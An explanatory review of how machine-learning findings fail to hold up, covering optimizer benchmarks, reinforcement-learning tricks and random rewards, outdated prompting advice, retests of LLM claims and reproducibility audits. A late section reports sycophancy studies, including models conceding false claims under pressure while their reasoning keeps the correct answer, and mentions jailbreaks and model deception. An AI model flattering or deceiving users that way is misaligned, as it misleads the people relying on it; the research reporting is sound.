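Inventors of optimizers usually report a speedup over AdamW. A speedup of 2 means AdamW needs twice as much text to reach the same loss. Wen and colleagues list published claims of 1.4 for SOAP and 2 for Muon, MARS and Sophia, among others. They suspected that the AdamW baselines were weak, because many of the papers took their baseline settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. When they used that recipe for a model of 100 million parameters and tuned only the learning rate, AdamW became up to twice as fast. A new optimizer that only matched the tuned AdamW would therefore have appeared up to twice as fast as the baseline.

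A benchmark by Wen and colleagues, first posted in September 2025, compares the optimizer AdamW with ten rivals on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla after the models in the study that proposed it, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Wen and colleagues trained with one, two, four and eight times that amount.

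They tuned each optimizer separately. Starting from settings similar to those its inventors had recommended, they varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. For AdamW this covered the learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size and four other settings. They ran the full search on six combinations of model size and amount of data, then on six more combinations searched only the settings that had proved sensitive to scale. Searching for every optimizer at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they fitted formulas that predict the best settings from model size and amount of data. They checked the formulas with one full search for AdamW at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

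| Optimizer | What it changes | Claimed speedup | Speedup that Wen and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | Uses the curvature of the loss | 2 | None of significance below 0.5 billion parameters |
| MARS | Reduces noise in the gradient | 2 | Under 1.2 on average for methods that treat each parameter separately |
| SOAP | Treats parameters as matrices | 1.4 | About 1.3 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |
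| Muon | Treats parameters as matrices | 2 | About 1.3 on small models, 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters |

No optimizer exceeded a 1.4x speedup over AdamW. SOAP's published speedup was the closest to the measured one, and the SOAP paper was among the few that had tuned the AdamW baseline independently.

The comparison behind the Sophia claim was careful but still misleading. Wen and colleagues found that Sophia's developers had correctly chosen the best learning rate for the baseline, AdamW, in their own code. But that code did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW did unusually badly under those conditions, and its best learning rate was much lower than it would otherwise have been.

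Giving every optimizer the same settings can make a comparison unfair. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, 0.5 for Kron and 0.6 for Lion, so holding it at 0.1 for all three favours AdamW. In one comparison, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over MARS.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup of 1.1 saves about 9 percent of the training text, but the models' test scores didn't improve. With the most training data, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 percent on ten language tests and the Muon model 66.98. Wen and colleagues measure the speedup in tokens instead of hours, because earlier work had kept the extra computation of matrix methods below 10 percent per step. An overhead near 10 percent would almost exactly cancel a speedup of 1.1.

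Muon's overhead can be much larger with less efficient code. Akhtar and colleagues, who found Muon harder to tune than AdamW under equal tuning budgets, also compared the two at equal data and at equal training time. At equal data, Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. But the standard single-GPU version of Muon took up 56 to 70 percent of the training time, against 6 to 9 percent for AdamW. As a result, AdamW was 3 to 7 percent ahead at equal time on two small language models, while Muon kept a clear lead on two image models. The language models had at most 34 million parameters, so these timings are weak evidence about large training runs, where engineers have more efficient versions of Muon and the relative overhead differs.

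### A benchmark with a different ranking

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi ran a similar project at about the same time. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they trained about 2,900 models, using some 30,000 GPU hours, to tune and compare their methods. Like Wen and colleagues, they found that it was hard to beat AdamW by much with poorly chosen settings and that several newer methods did beat it, but they disagreed with them about which ones. On models of 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS did best by a wide margin. SOAP was ahead of AdamW in shorter runs but fell behind it in longer ones.

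Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. A gradient computed from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the text, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch 64 times as large has one-eighth the error. With small batches, this noise is the main obstacle, and methods that average it out do better. As batches grow, the noise shrinks and how well the optimizer uses the gradient matters more.

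Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, whereas Wen and colleagues never used fewer than 400,000. The likely reason is hardware. Semenov's group appears to have used between one and eight GPUs for most runs, which suits small batches. Wen's group had 128 of Google's TPU chips, equivalent to about 12 of the same GPUs, and needed larger batches to keep them busy. Each group's ranking may be right for people with similar hardware.

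Batch size probably does not explain everything. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, the opposite of what the noise argument predicts. They also obtained their result for models of 720 million parameters with batches of about a million tokens, well above the other group's minimum.

The rest of the gap may come from tuning. At a comparable model size, Wen and colleagues found that the best learning rates were between 0.004 and 0.008, while Semenov and colleagues mostly carried over rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models. Wen and colleagues also gave Muon a separately tuned learning rate for the embedding layers, which convert tokens into numbers. They did not test AdEMAMix, so their results cannot confirm or contradict its first place.

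Semenov and colleagues also showed how much an optimizer's ranking can depend on default settings. SOAP's inventors had reported that it beat AdamW, using a popular public codebase. The codebase's defaults lowered the learning rate to only 10 percent of its peak by the end of the run, applied very little weight decay, and added an extra penalty called z-loss. When Semenov and colleagues lowered the final rate to 1 percent of the peak, raised the weight decay to 0.1 and removed the penalty, AdamW beat SOAP on a model of 583 million parameters. Defaults also affected Muon's results. Its original version applies no weight decay to the matrices that make up most of the network, and a version that does performed much better at all three model sizes tested.

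They also tested two common rules of thumb. Many developers set β₂, which controls how quickly AdamW's average v discounts old gradients, to 0.95, but 0.999 worked better over longer runs. A published recommendation is to spend a quarter of the Chinchilla amount of training on warmup, the period when the learning rate climbs to its peak. This failed for most optimizers, though a long warmup helped Lion and a few others.

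### Gains that survived

The benchmarks leave little doubt that some optimizers improve on AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that matrix methods beat a well-tuned AdamW at every model size they tested, and by more when there was more training data. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) tuned the learning rates for each model size and data budget and still found that Muon's loss was 0.03 to 0.20 lower than AdamW's on models with 60 million parameters.

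It is less clear whether Muon's advantage disappears in large models. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to 16 runs and predicted that, with 20 training tokens per parameter, Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the size of their largest model. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon to reach the same loss. The fitted curves for the two optimizers were nearly parallel, so Muon's saving hardly changed as the computation increased. The paper was promoting its own variant of Muon, with a reported saving of 2.01 times.

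In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) have since compared AdamW, Muon and SOAP on much larger models, with between 8 billion and 72 billion parameters, trained on one or three trillion tokens of text. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. This doesn't directly contradict the prediction, because a trillion tokens is 125 per parameter for the 8-billion model, about six times the Chinchilla amount, and matrix methods do better with more data. But developers now often train well past the Chinchilla amount, so the NVIDIA result is closer to practice. One weakness is that Khona and colleagues carried learning rates over between optimizers by matching the average update size, which is less thorough than searching separately for each optimizer's best rate.

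At the largest batch size tested, 100 million tokens, AdamW's results got worse, while Muon and SOAP stayed stable. Large batches let a developer split the work across many more chips, so Muon may be more useful to a company with a large cluster than its speedup per token suggests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon for pretraining. Muon was therefore worth adopting even though the original claim for it was too high.

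### Tricks for teaching models to reason

Researchers who test optimizers at least agree on measuring the loss on unseen text. Reinforcement learning tricks are harder to compare, because the training is noisier and each group starts from a different model. Reinforcement learning is now the main way to improve a language model's reasoning after pretraining. Typically, the model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. GRPO and DAPO are two popular versions of this procedure, both based on the older PPO. Researchers give conflicting advice about three of its details.

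**Advantage normalization** sets how strongly each answer pushes on the model. GRPO takes the answers to one problem, subtracts their average reward, and divides by their standard deviation:

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward and A is its advantage. If four of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it gets +2.65 and the others −0.38. A method called REINFORCE++ takes the average and the standard deviation over the whole batch of problems. Another, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average and doesn't divide, because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems.

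**Clipping** limits how far one update can change the probability of each token. With the traditional limit of 0.2, training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a fifth, for example from 0.10 to 0.12. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 to let unlikely tokens gain more probability and keep the model's answers varied.

**Loss aggregation** is how the procedure combines each token's contribution to the loss. GRPO averages within each answer first, so a token in a 100-token answer counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. DAPO averages over all tokens together, which gives more weight to long answers.

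In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba and several universities (2025) tested the conflicting advice in one codebase. They used the Qwen3 language models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version, straight from pretraining, and an "aligned" version, which had been trained further. They trained these models on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems and scored them on six collections of mathematics questions.

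| Choice | Conflicting advice | What the retest found |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the standard deviation | GRPO divides, Dr. GRPO does not | With batch-wide normalization, leaving it out helped on easy problems and made little difference on hard ones |
| Upper clipping limit | 0.2 in PPO, 0.28 in DAPO | The higher limit helped aligned models; on base models it did little or did harm |
| Averaging the loss | By answer in GRPO, by token in DAPO | By token was better for base models, by answer for aligned ones |
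| Ignoring answers that exceed the length limit | DAPO recommends a form of this | It helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens and did little at 20,000 |

How much the rewards vary explains some of these results. On easy problems the model soon gets nearly everything right, so the rewards hardly vary and their standard deviation approaches zero. Dividing by such a small number makes the updates huge and the training unstable. Rewards stay varied on hard problems, so dividing makes little difference.

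Liu and colleagues also found that in an aligned model with a limit of 0.2, clipping mostly held back connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often open a new line of reasoning. With a limit of 0.28, it mostly affected common words like "is" and "the". In the base models, clipping affected only about 0.3 percent of cases.

Even when a setting helped, its best value differed between models. The aligned model with 4 billion parameters kept improving as the upper limit rose to 0.32, the highest value tried. The one with 8 billion did best at 0.28, the value most researchers copy from DAPO.

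Liu and colleagues then built a simpler method for base models, Lite PPO, which adds two techniques to a basic form of PPO, while DAPO combines five. One technique subtracts the average reward for the problem and divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and the other averages the loss by token. Lite PPO beat both DAPO and GRPO, whose scores on the smaller base model peaked and then collapsed.

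This is good evidence that a long list of tricks is unnecessary in this setting, but weaker evidence that these two are the right ones. Liu and colleagues picked them because they had done best on the same models and the same six tests, which favours them over methods developed elsewhere. The published configuration lists a single seed, 42, and the shaded bands in the plots show how much a curve fluctuates during training, not how much results vary between runs. The team compared two ways of calculating the divisor for Lite PPO but don't report a run without one, although dropping it had helped on easy problems in their earlier test. They also note that all the models belong to the Qwen3 family, so other models may behave differently.

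### Gains from random rewards

Another 2025 experiment gave a stronger reason to test tricks on more than one family of models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, but assigned rewards at random instead of checking the answers. This was a negative control, a test in which the method should have no effect. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with rewards for correct answers.

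Shao and colleagues originally reported that other useless rewards also raised scores, by 24.1 points when answers were rewarded for matching an incorrect key and by 13.8 points when they were rewarded only for their format. When they tried such rewards on Llama3 and OLMo2, models from other developers, they often saw no improvement.

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping keeps the effects of random rewards from cancelling out, even though the rewards push an answer down as often as up. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise by 0.1 in one update, but a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. The training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, in 65 percent of its answers before the training and in more than 90 percent afterwards. On this account,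 the random rewards only made the model use an existing habit more often.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They calculated the size of the clipping effect and concluded that it provides no useful learning signal when rewards are random. They found that clipping makes a model's answers more predictable, but that predictability alone does not raise its scores. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, which suggests that the gains are not limited to Qwen2.5-Math. They cite an opposing study by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

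A more worrying possibility is that the model had already seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the pretraining text of Qwen2.5-Math contained MATH-500 problems, and that random rewards mainly help the model recall them. The paper tested this on newly generated calculation problems that the model could not have seen. The model improved steadily with correct rewards, but training became unstable with random rewards, and scores collapsed with inverted ones. This is consistent with the MATH-500 gains coming from memory. But the two sets also contain different kinds of problems, and a habit such as reasoning in code might help with only one of them.

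The gains may also reflect how researchers measured the baseline. Shao's group reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a meaningless prompt, with no training, improved Qwen2.5-Math's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. When a model does badly because of its prompt, almost any training might improve its score by helping it find a better format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that training that is claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat what a good prompt achieves without training.

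The theory of noisy rewards makes the result look like an exception. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. When a checker makes random mistakes, they explain, the useful part of the signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

If the checker makes each mistake 20 percent of the time, J is 0.6 and the model still learns, only more slowly. If a coin toss decides the reward, both error rates are 50 percent, J is zero, and the model should learn nothing. Several experiments agree with this. Lv and colleagues, one of the groups in the review, reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions while training the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Its MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with accurate rewards. When they reversed half of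 the rewards, the model did not learn.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. It gave random rewards to OLMo-2 models from different stages of development and found that the later version changed more than the earlier one, even when the answers and rewards were identical. In another test, the input was a string of random tokens, either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply, although the reward carried no information in either case. The paper proposes that random rewards can bring out an ability that the model already has and the prompt calls up, but cannot supply one that is missing.

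Researchers have not settled which explanation is right, and more than one may be. Whatever the explanation, if random rewards can add 21 points to Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500, a similar gain from a new kind of reward is not evidence that the reward works. A researcher also needs to run the random-reward control, and to repeat the test on a different family of models and on problems written after the model was trained.

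### Batch normalization and networks without it

Batch normalization is an older trick that works for a different reason than its inventors gave. The noise experiment by Santurkar and colleagues ruled out stable inputs as the explanation but did not show what batch normalization does instead. One way to find out is to build networks that do batch normalization's jobs by other means.

In *Fixup Initialization* (2019), Zhang, Dauphin and Ma trained very deep networks without normalization. They chose the starting parameters so that each group of layers initially adds nothing to the signal passing through its shortcut connection. Training was stable even with 10,000 layers. So for very deep networks, much of normalization's benefit comes from keeping updates to a manageable size early in training.

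In *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), Brock, De, Smith and Simonyan listed four benefits of batch normalization and replaced them one by one. Batch normalization weakens the layers' contribution relative to the shortcut connection, keeps the average signal from drifting, mildly discourages memorising, and makes large batches practical. To train with large batches without it, for example, they shrank any gradient that was too big in proportion to the parameters it would change. Their best network identified 86.5 percent of ImageNet test images correctly, a record at the time for models trained only on that collection.

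These networks show that batch normalization is unnecessary, but a researcher who simply deletes it loses the four functions it performed.

Language models use a related method, layer normalization, which rescales the values within each example instead of across a batch. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues noticed that these layers tend to squash their inputs along an S-shaped curve, so they replaced each layer with a simple function of that shape, tanh(αx) with a learned α, followed by a learned scale and offset. The resulting models generally matched or exceeded the originals on images and text. Yann LeCun, a co-author, had argued in 2017 that engineering usually comes before theory, and here an observation about what the layers did led to a simpler replacement before anyone had a full theory of why they worked.

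## Beliefs about prompts and models that went out of date

Training recipes stay in use for years, but developers replace their language models every few months. Even a correct, carefully tested finding about one model can therefore soon be out of date. It becomes a superstition when people apply it to newer models without testing it again, just as people used dropout outside the setting where it originally worked. Advice about prompts is especially prone to this because anyone can copy a sentence from a post, and nothing visibly breaks when the sentence stops helping.

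### Thinking step by step

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised the accuracy of a GPT-3-family model from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on one set of problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. A plausible explanation is that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it answers at once, it has to fit the whole problem into that amount. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it build on its intermediate results. Researchers call prompting a model to do this chain-of-thought prompting.

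People came to recommend telling models to think step by step for every kind of question. *To CoT or not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, models that answered directly did almost as well, unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

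Then developers began training models to reason at length before answering, whether or not the user asks. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much the phrase still helped. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt, because a model's answer to the same question often varies.

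Asking a model to think step by step, rather than to answer directly, raised average accuracy by 13.5 points in Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4 in GPT-4o mini, though the last gain could be chance. These models are not designed to reason at length. Among those that are, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3, while answers took 20 to 80 percent longer. Even the larger gains overstate the benefit to users, because many ordinary models already write out some steps unless told not to. The request also made answers more variable and sometimes caused errors on questions that a model otherwise got right.

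A replication on a personal blog, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, found that GPT-4 variants and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored between 93 and 96 percent on GSM8K and a test of common sense, with or without the phrase "Let's think step by step". This is weak evidence that the phrase does nothing, because models with such high scores have little room to improve. It does show that the phrase can no longer produce the 30-point gain on GSM8K that it did in 2022. The advice went out of date partly because it was right and developers built the behavior into the models.

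### Tips, threats and expert personas

The other popular habits had much weaker evidence from the start. In December 2023 a Twitter user called "thebes" asked GPT-4 for a piece of code and reported that its answers were 6 percent longer when the prompt promised a $20 tip and 11 percent longer for $200. Each figure was an average of five answers, and longer answers are not necessarily better. Finxter's *Are LLMs Greedy?* tried tips of different sizes on a coding request to GPT-4 Turbo. The quality of the answer fell by 27 percent for a tip of ten cents and rose by 57 percent for a million dollars. Because the test used only one request, these swings are better evidence of how much the answers vary than of any effect of tips.

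Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said on a podcast in May 2025 that models tend to do better if you threaten them. The Wharton group's third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), tested both tips and threats on five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini Flash), again asking each question 25 times per prompt. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and a set of engineering questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some prompts offered a thousand or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to punch the model or report it to human resources. These prompts generally did not change average accuracy significantly, but accuracy on single questions rose or fell by as much as about 35 points.

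The group's first report had found the same pattern for politeness. The group asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each GPQA question 100 times per prompt, comparing "please" with "I order you". Politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others, and neither wording was better overall.

Many prompt guides also advise telling the model that it is an expert, for example a physicist. In the fourth report, *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this on six models, with 25 tries per question. An expert persona that matched the subject made no significant difference to accuracy, except for modest gains in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Personas with little knowledge, such as a toddler, often lowered accuracy. So a persona can change accuracy, but mostly by lowering it, because a model can play someone who knows less than it does but gains no knowledge from being called an expert.

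Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar result in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, which found that personas did not help on average across 2,410 factual questions. Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the answers raised accuracy substantially, but the researchers' methods for picking it in advance often did no better than choosing at random. Picking afterwards produces a gain by chance alone, as reporting the best of several runs does. If a model has an independent, even chance of answering a question correctly under each of ten personas, at least one answer will be right 99.9 percent of the time.

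These tests only use questions with one right answer, so they cannot show whether a persona improves the tone of a letter or keeps a tutor's explanations at the right level. The models tested are also old. The finding that tips don't work comes from tests of GPT-4o and its contemporaries, and anyone who repeats it about a model from late 2026 is relying on the same sort of outdated evidence as people who recommend tipping.

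### Why a useless phrase seems to work

People who use chatbots see single answers, not averages, and they tend to try a trick just after something has gone wrong. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 60 percent of the time, whatever the prompt. If a user responds to ten wrong answers by promising a tip and asking again, about six of the new answers will be right, and the tip will appear to have fixed them. Asking again without the tip would have fixed about six as well, but few people try that.

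A phrase can also help on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. Suppose a threat raises accuracy from 50 to 70 percent on half of all questions and lowers it from 50 to 30 percent on the other half. Average accuracy stays at 50 percent, but a user whose questions mostly come from the first half would correctly conclude that threats help, while a colleague with questions mostly from the second half would correctly conclude that they hurt. The Wharton group warns against general formulas because nobody knows beforehand whether a phrase will help or hurt on a new question.

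How much of the spread that the Wharton group measured is real is harder to say. If a model has an even chance of being right on a question, and researchers ask it 25 times with a threat and 25 times without, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 25) ≈ 0.14

or 14 points, even when the threat does nothing. Across 198 such questions, the largest gap in each direction would average about 39 points. Many GPQA questions are easier or harder than that for a given model and so vary less, but the group also compared several prompts on several models, which gives chance more opportunities. Gaps of 35 points are therefore not good evidence, by themselves, that the threat mattered on those particular questions. Someone would have to ask the same questions again and see whether the same ones moved.

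A company that sends nearly the same request to a model thousands of times a day can test wordings on its own task. A wording effect that cancels out across a benchmark may be useful there. The company still has to score the winning prompt on fresh questions, because the best of several candidates usually looks better than it is, as Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting loops showed.

### Fifty findings, retested

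Beliefs about what models cannot do go out of date in the same way as beliefs about how to prompt them. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) took 50 widely cited claims about language models and ran the same set-up for each on 20 newer models, released between July 2024 and September 2026 by eight developers. The claims date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to a Russian-language article, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026).

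For each claim, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to the effect across model release dates and used it to estimate the effect on September 30, 2026. They divided that estimate by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is unchanged and 0 means it has gone. They call a claim expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains. In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55 percent of the works it cited did not exist. On the simplest reading of the rule, that claim expires when the trend line falls to 11 percent.

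| Verdict | Claims | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Miscounting letters; inventing citations; dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules); inventing names of software packages |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Praising what the user already likes; models that act as judges favoring their own answers; choosing "random" numbers unevenly |

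Most of the expired claims describe failures of ability, which developers were trying to fix. Claims about models' preferences and habits of judgment stayed true for longer. Gubailovsky reports that the expired effects lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived, a tendency to reason too long over simple arithmetic, disappeared within a month and a half of publication, while a habit of describing Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

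An expired claim may have been correct when it was made. GPT-3.5 did invent more than half of its citations in that test, and it would presumably do so again. The claim expired because people now use other models. The mistake is to remember the result as "language models invent citations", which extends a 2023 measurement of one model to all language models. Luck may also have exaggerated some original results, which would then have shrunk on a retest even if models had not changed. The trend lines start with models from July 2024, so for older claims they cannot separate luck from changes in the models without the reproduction checks that Queen and Zou also ran.

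The 16-month average also needs care because it covers only claims that have already expired. Claims that still hold will last longer, and one published in late 2025 has had less than a year to fail. Gubailovsky's more cautious figure is that about 60 percent of the reported flaws were still noticeable in new models two years after publication.

### What this means for older safety findings

Eleven of the 50 claims concern deception and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Six of the 11 expired (55 percent), compared with 16 of the other 39 (41 percent). With so few claims, the difference could easily be due to chance. If one of the six had survived, the share would have been 45 percent.

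An AI safety writer who cites a 2023 paper to show that language models abandon correct answers when challenged is probably describing models that few people still use. But the evidence doesn't show that sycophancy has been solved, since another form of it, praise that follows the user's preference, got stronger over the same period.

Rerunning the original test can also miss a fault that now appears elsewhere. In *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure*, Huang (2026) had a second language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted its arguments over as many as 25 turns. Huang tested four commercial systems and three versions of the small open model Olmo 3, using 100 questions built on false assumptions and 100 unethical requests. Every model gave way more often as the conversation went on, so short tests understated the problem. The adaptive user also made models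 give way more often than prewritten scripts did. In the models whose reasoning Huang could read, the correct position often remained in the reasoning while the answer conceded the point. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely linked to giving way, which casts doubt on the practice of adding emotional pressure to prompts to improve accuracy.

Averages across a panel of models also hide differences that matter to users of any one model. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which users repeated the same false statement to seven models. The most resistant model affirmed it in 0.08 percent of its responses and the least resistant in 12.3 percent, about 150 times as often. Queen and Zou acknowledge that a claim can expire while the effect remains strong in individual models.

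A fault that has faded can also return. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised almost any idea users gave it. The company said it had relied too heavily on users' immediate reactions in training. A later change in training could revive another supposedly expired fault just as quickly, and researchers would miss it if they had stopped testing for it.

Some safety findings last longer because they show only that a behavior is possible. If an experiment shows that a model can deceive its users under certain conditions, later models that behave honestly do not refute it. A claim about how often models deceive, or how well a defense works, depends on the model, so writers who cite one should give the model and its date, and should look for a retest before treating the number as current.

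Queen and Zou chose widely cited claims, so their percentages do not generalize to safety research as a whole. Developers are most likely to fix well-known failures, or to include them in training data by accident, so obscure findings may last longer. Each retest used the original set-up, so a verdict of "expired" can mean either that the tendency has gone or that models now handle that particular test.

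### Out of date on arrival

Slow publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the study came out online. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026, when 69 percent of the studies tested models at least a year old. Nearly nine in ten of the studies were journal articles, which take longer to appear than the preprints that machine learning researchers mostly rely on. In 2024 the median model age was 504 days for journal articles and 226 for preprints.

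*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) discusses a study, published in *PLOS One* in April 2026, which found that doctoral students consistently beat generative AI on certain biology questions. The study tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not dispute the experiment, and its authors acknowledged this limitation, but the wider conclusion is out of date. Turner recommends posting such results before peer review. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 studies and other records, includes a tutoring system whose model was about 519 days old at publication, with no retest on a successor.

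Retesting the original model is also often impossible because its provider has retired it. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that the number of papers citing retired models, or models being retired, nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid this problem, and more than half of recent studies use at least one. But the most popular sizes in those studies are 7 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the systems most people use. Researchers can therefore study a small model that will remain available, or a more widely used commercial one that may be retired before others can check the result.

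## How often published results can be reproduced

A withdrawn model is only one obstacle to retesting a published result. A researcher who suspects that a trick in a paper does nothing would normally run the paper's code to confirm the reported score, then remove the trick and run it again. In 2026 several groups used AI agents to find out how often the first run succeeds. For recent machine learning papers it usually succeeds only in part, although some of the failures were due to the agents' own mistakes.

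### From volunteers to agents

Volunteers used to retest published papers by hand. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a regular event for doing so, began at the ICLR conference in 2018, according to the ML Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026). In 2019 it became part of a wider program at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) that also asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist and release their code.

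More authors released their code. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023) found code for 49.1 percent of papers at the 2018 conference and 69.7 percent at the 2019 one. Its search could miss code hosted outside GitHub, and another count had put the 2019 figure at 74.4 percent. The rise is weak evidence that the program worked, because code sharing may have been growing anyway and there was no comparison group of papers outside the program.

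Volunteers cannot keep up with the number of papers. The challenge is now an official track of NeurIPS 2026, where it accepted 16 papers, while ICLR alone received 19,619 submissions for 2026, up from 1,013 for 2018 (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). AI agents that install software and run experiments unsupervised can now check hundreds of papers.

### SAI's audit of ICML 2026

On July 22, 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an audit of all 168 oral papers at ICML, another of the field's main conferences. The organizers had selected these papers, 0.7 percent of 23,918 submissions, for talks. SAI's system read each paper, downloaded the code, models and data, set up the software, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper's claims.

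Only 104 of the papers had open code, but SAI completed 105 reruns. Jiqizhixin's *OpenAI Researcher: We No Longer Read Papers* (2026), a Chinese news article about the audit, does not explain the difference. SAI reproduced more than 40 percent of a paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80 percent in 8.

News reports disagree about the total from which those 34 and 8 papers come. Jiqizhixin counts them among the 105 completed reruns. Cheng Qian (2026), in *AI Checks Back Through 100 Years of Papers*, counts them among the 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The smaller total is probably right, because SAI also calculated its scores separately for papers with at least one, three and five claims, and a count restricted to the last group would fit that. The choice makes little difference to the result:

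| Papers in which SAI reproduced | Out of 92 | Out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 percent of claims (34 papers) | 37% | 32% |
| More than 80 percent of claims (8 papers) | 9% | 8% |

Cheng's article also describes the other 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce. This is an overstatement, because the 58 would include a paper with ten claims even if SAI had confirmed four of them.

In the median paper, SAI reproduced 28 to 30 percent of the claims, counting as failures any experiments it never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. Excluding those experiments raises the median to between 42 and 50 percent. Unfinished experiments therefore account for a good part of the shortfall, but SAI still failed to reproduce at least half of the claims it fully tested in a typical paper.

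SAI also estimated what it would cost to rerun every experiment in full at Google Cloud's public prices. The median was about $8,900 per paper. Seventeen of the 105 papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. If a paper ran each experiment once, repeating everything with five seeds would raise the median cost to about $44,500, which few readers can pay to check whether a result was due to chance.

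### AuditOwl and the missing trail

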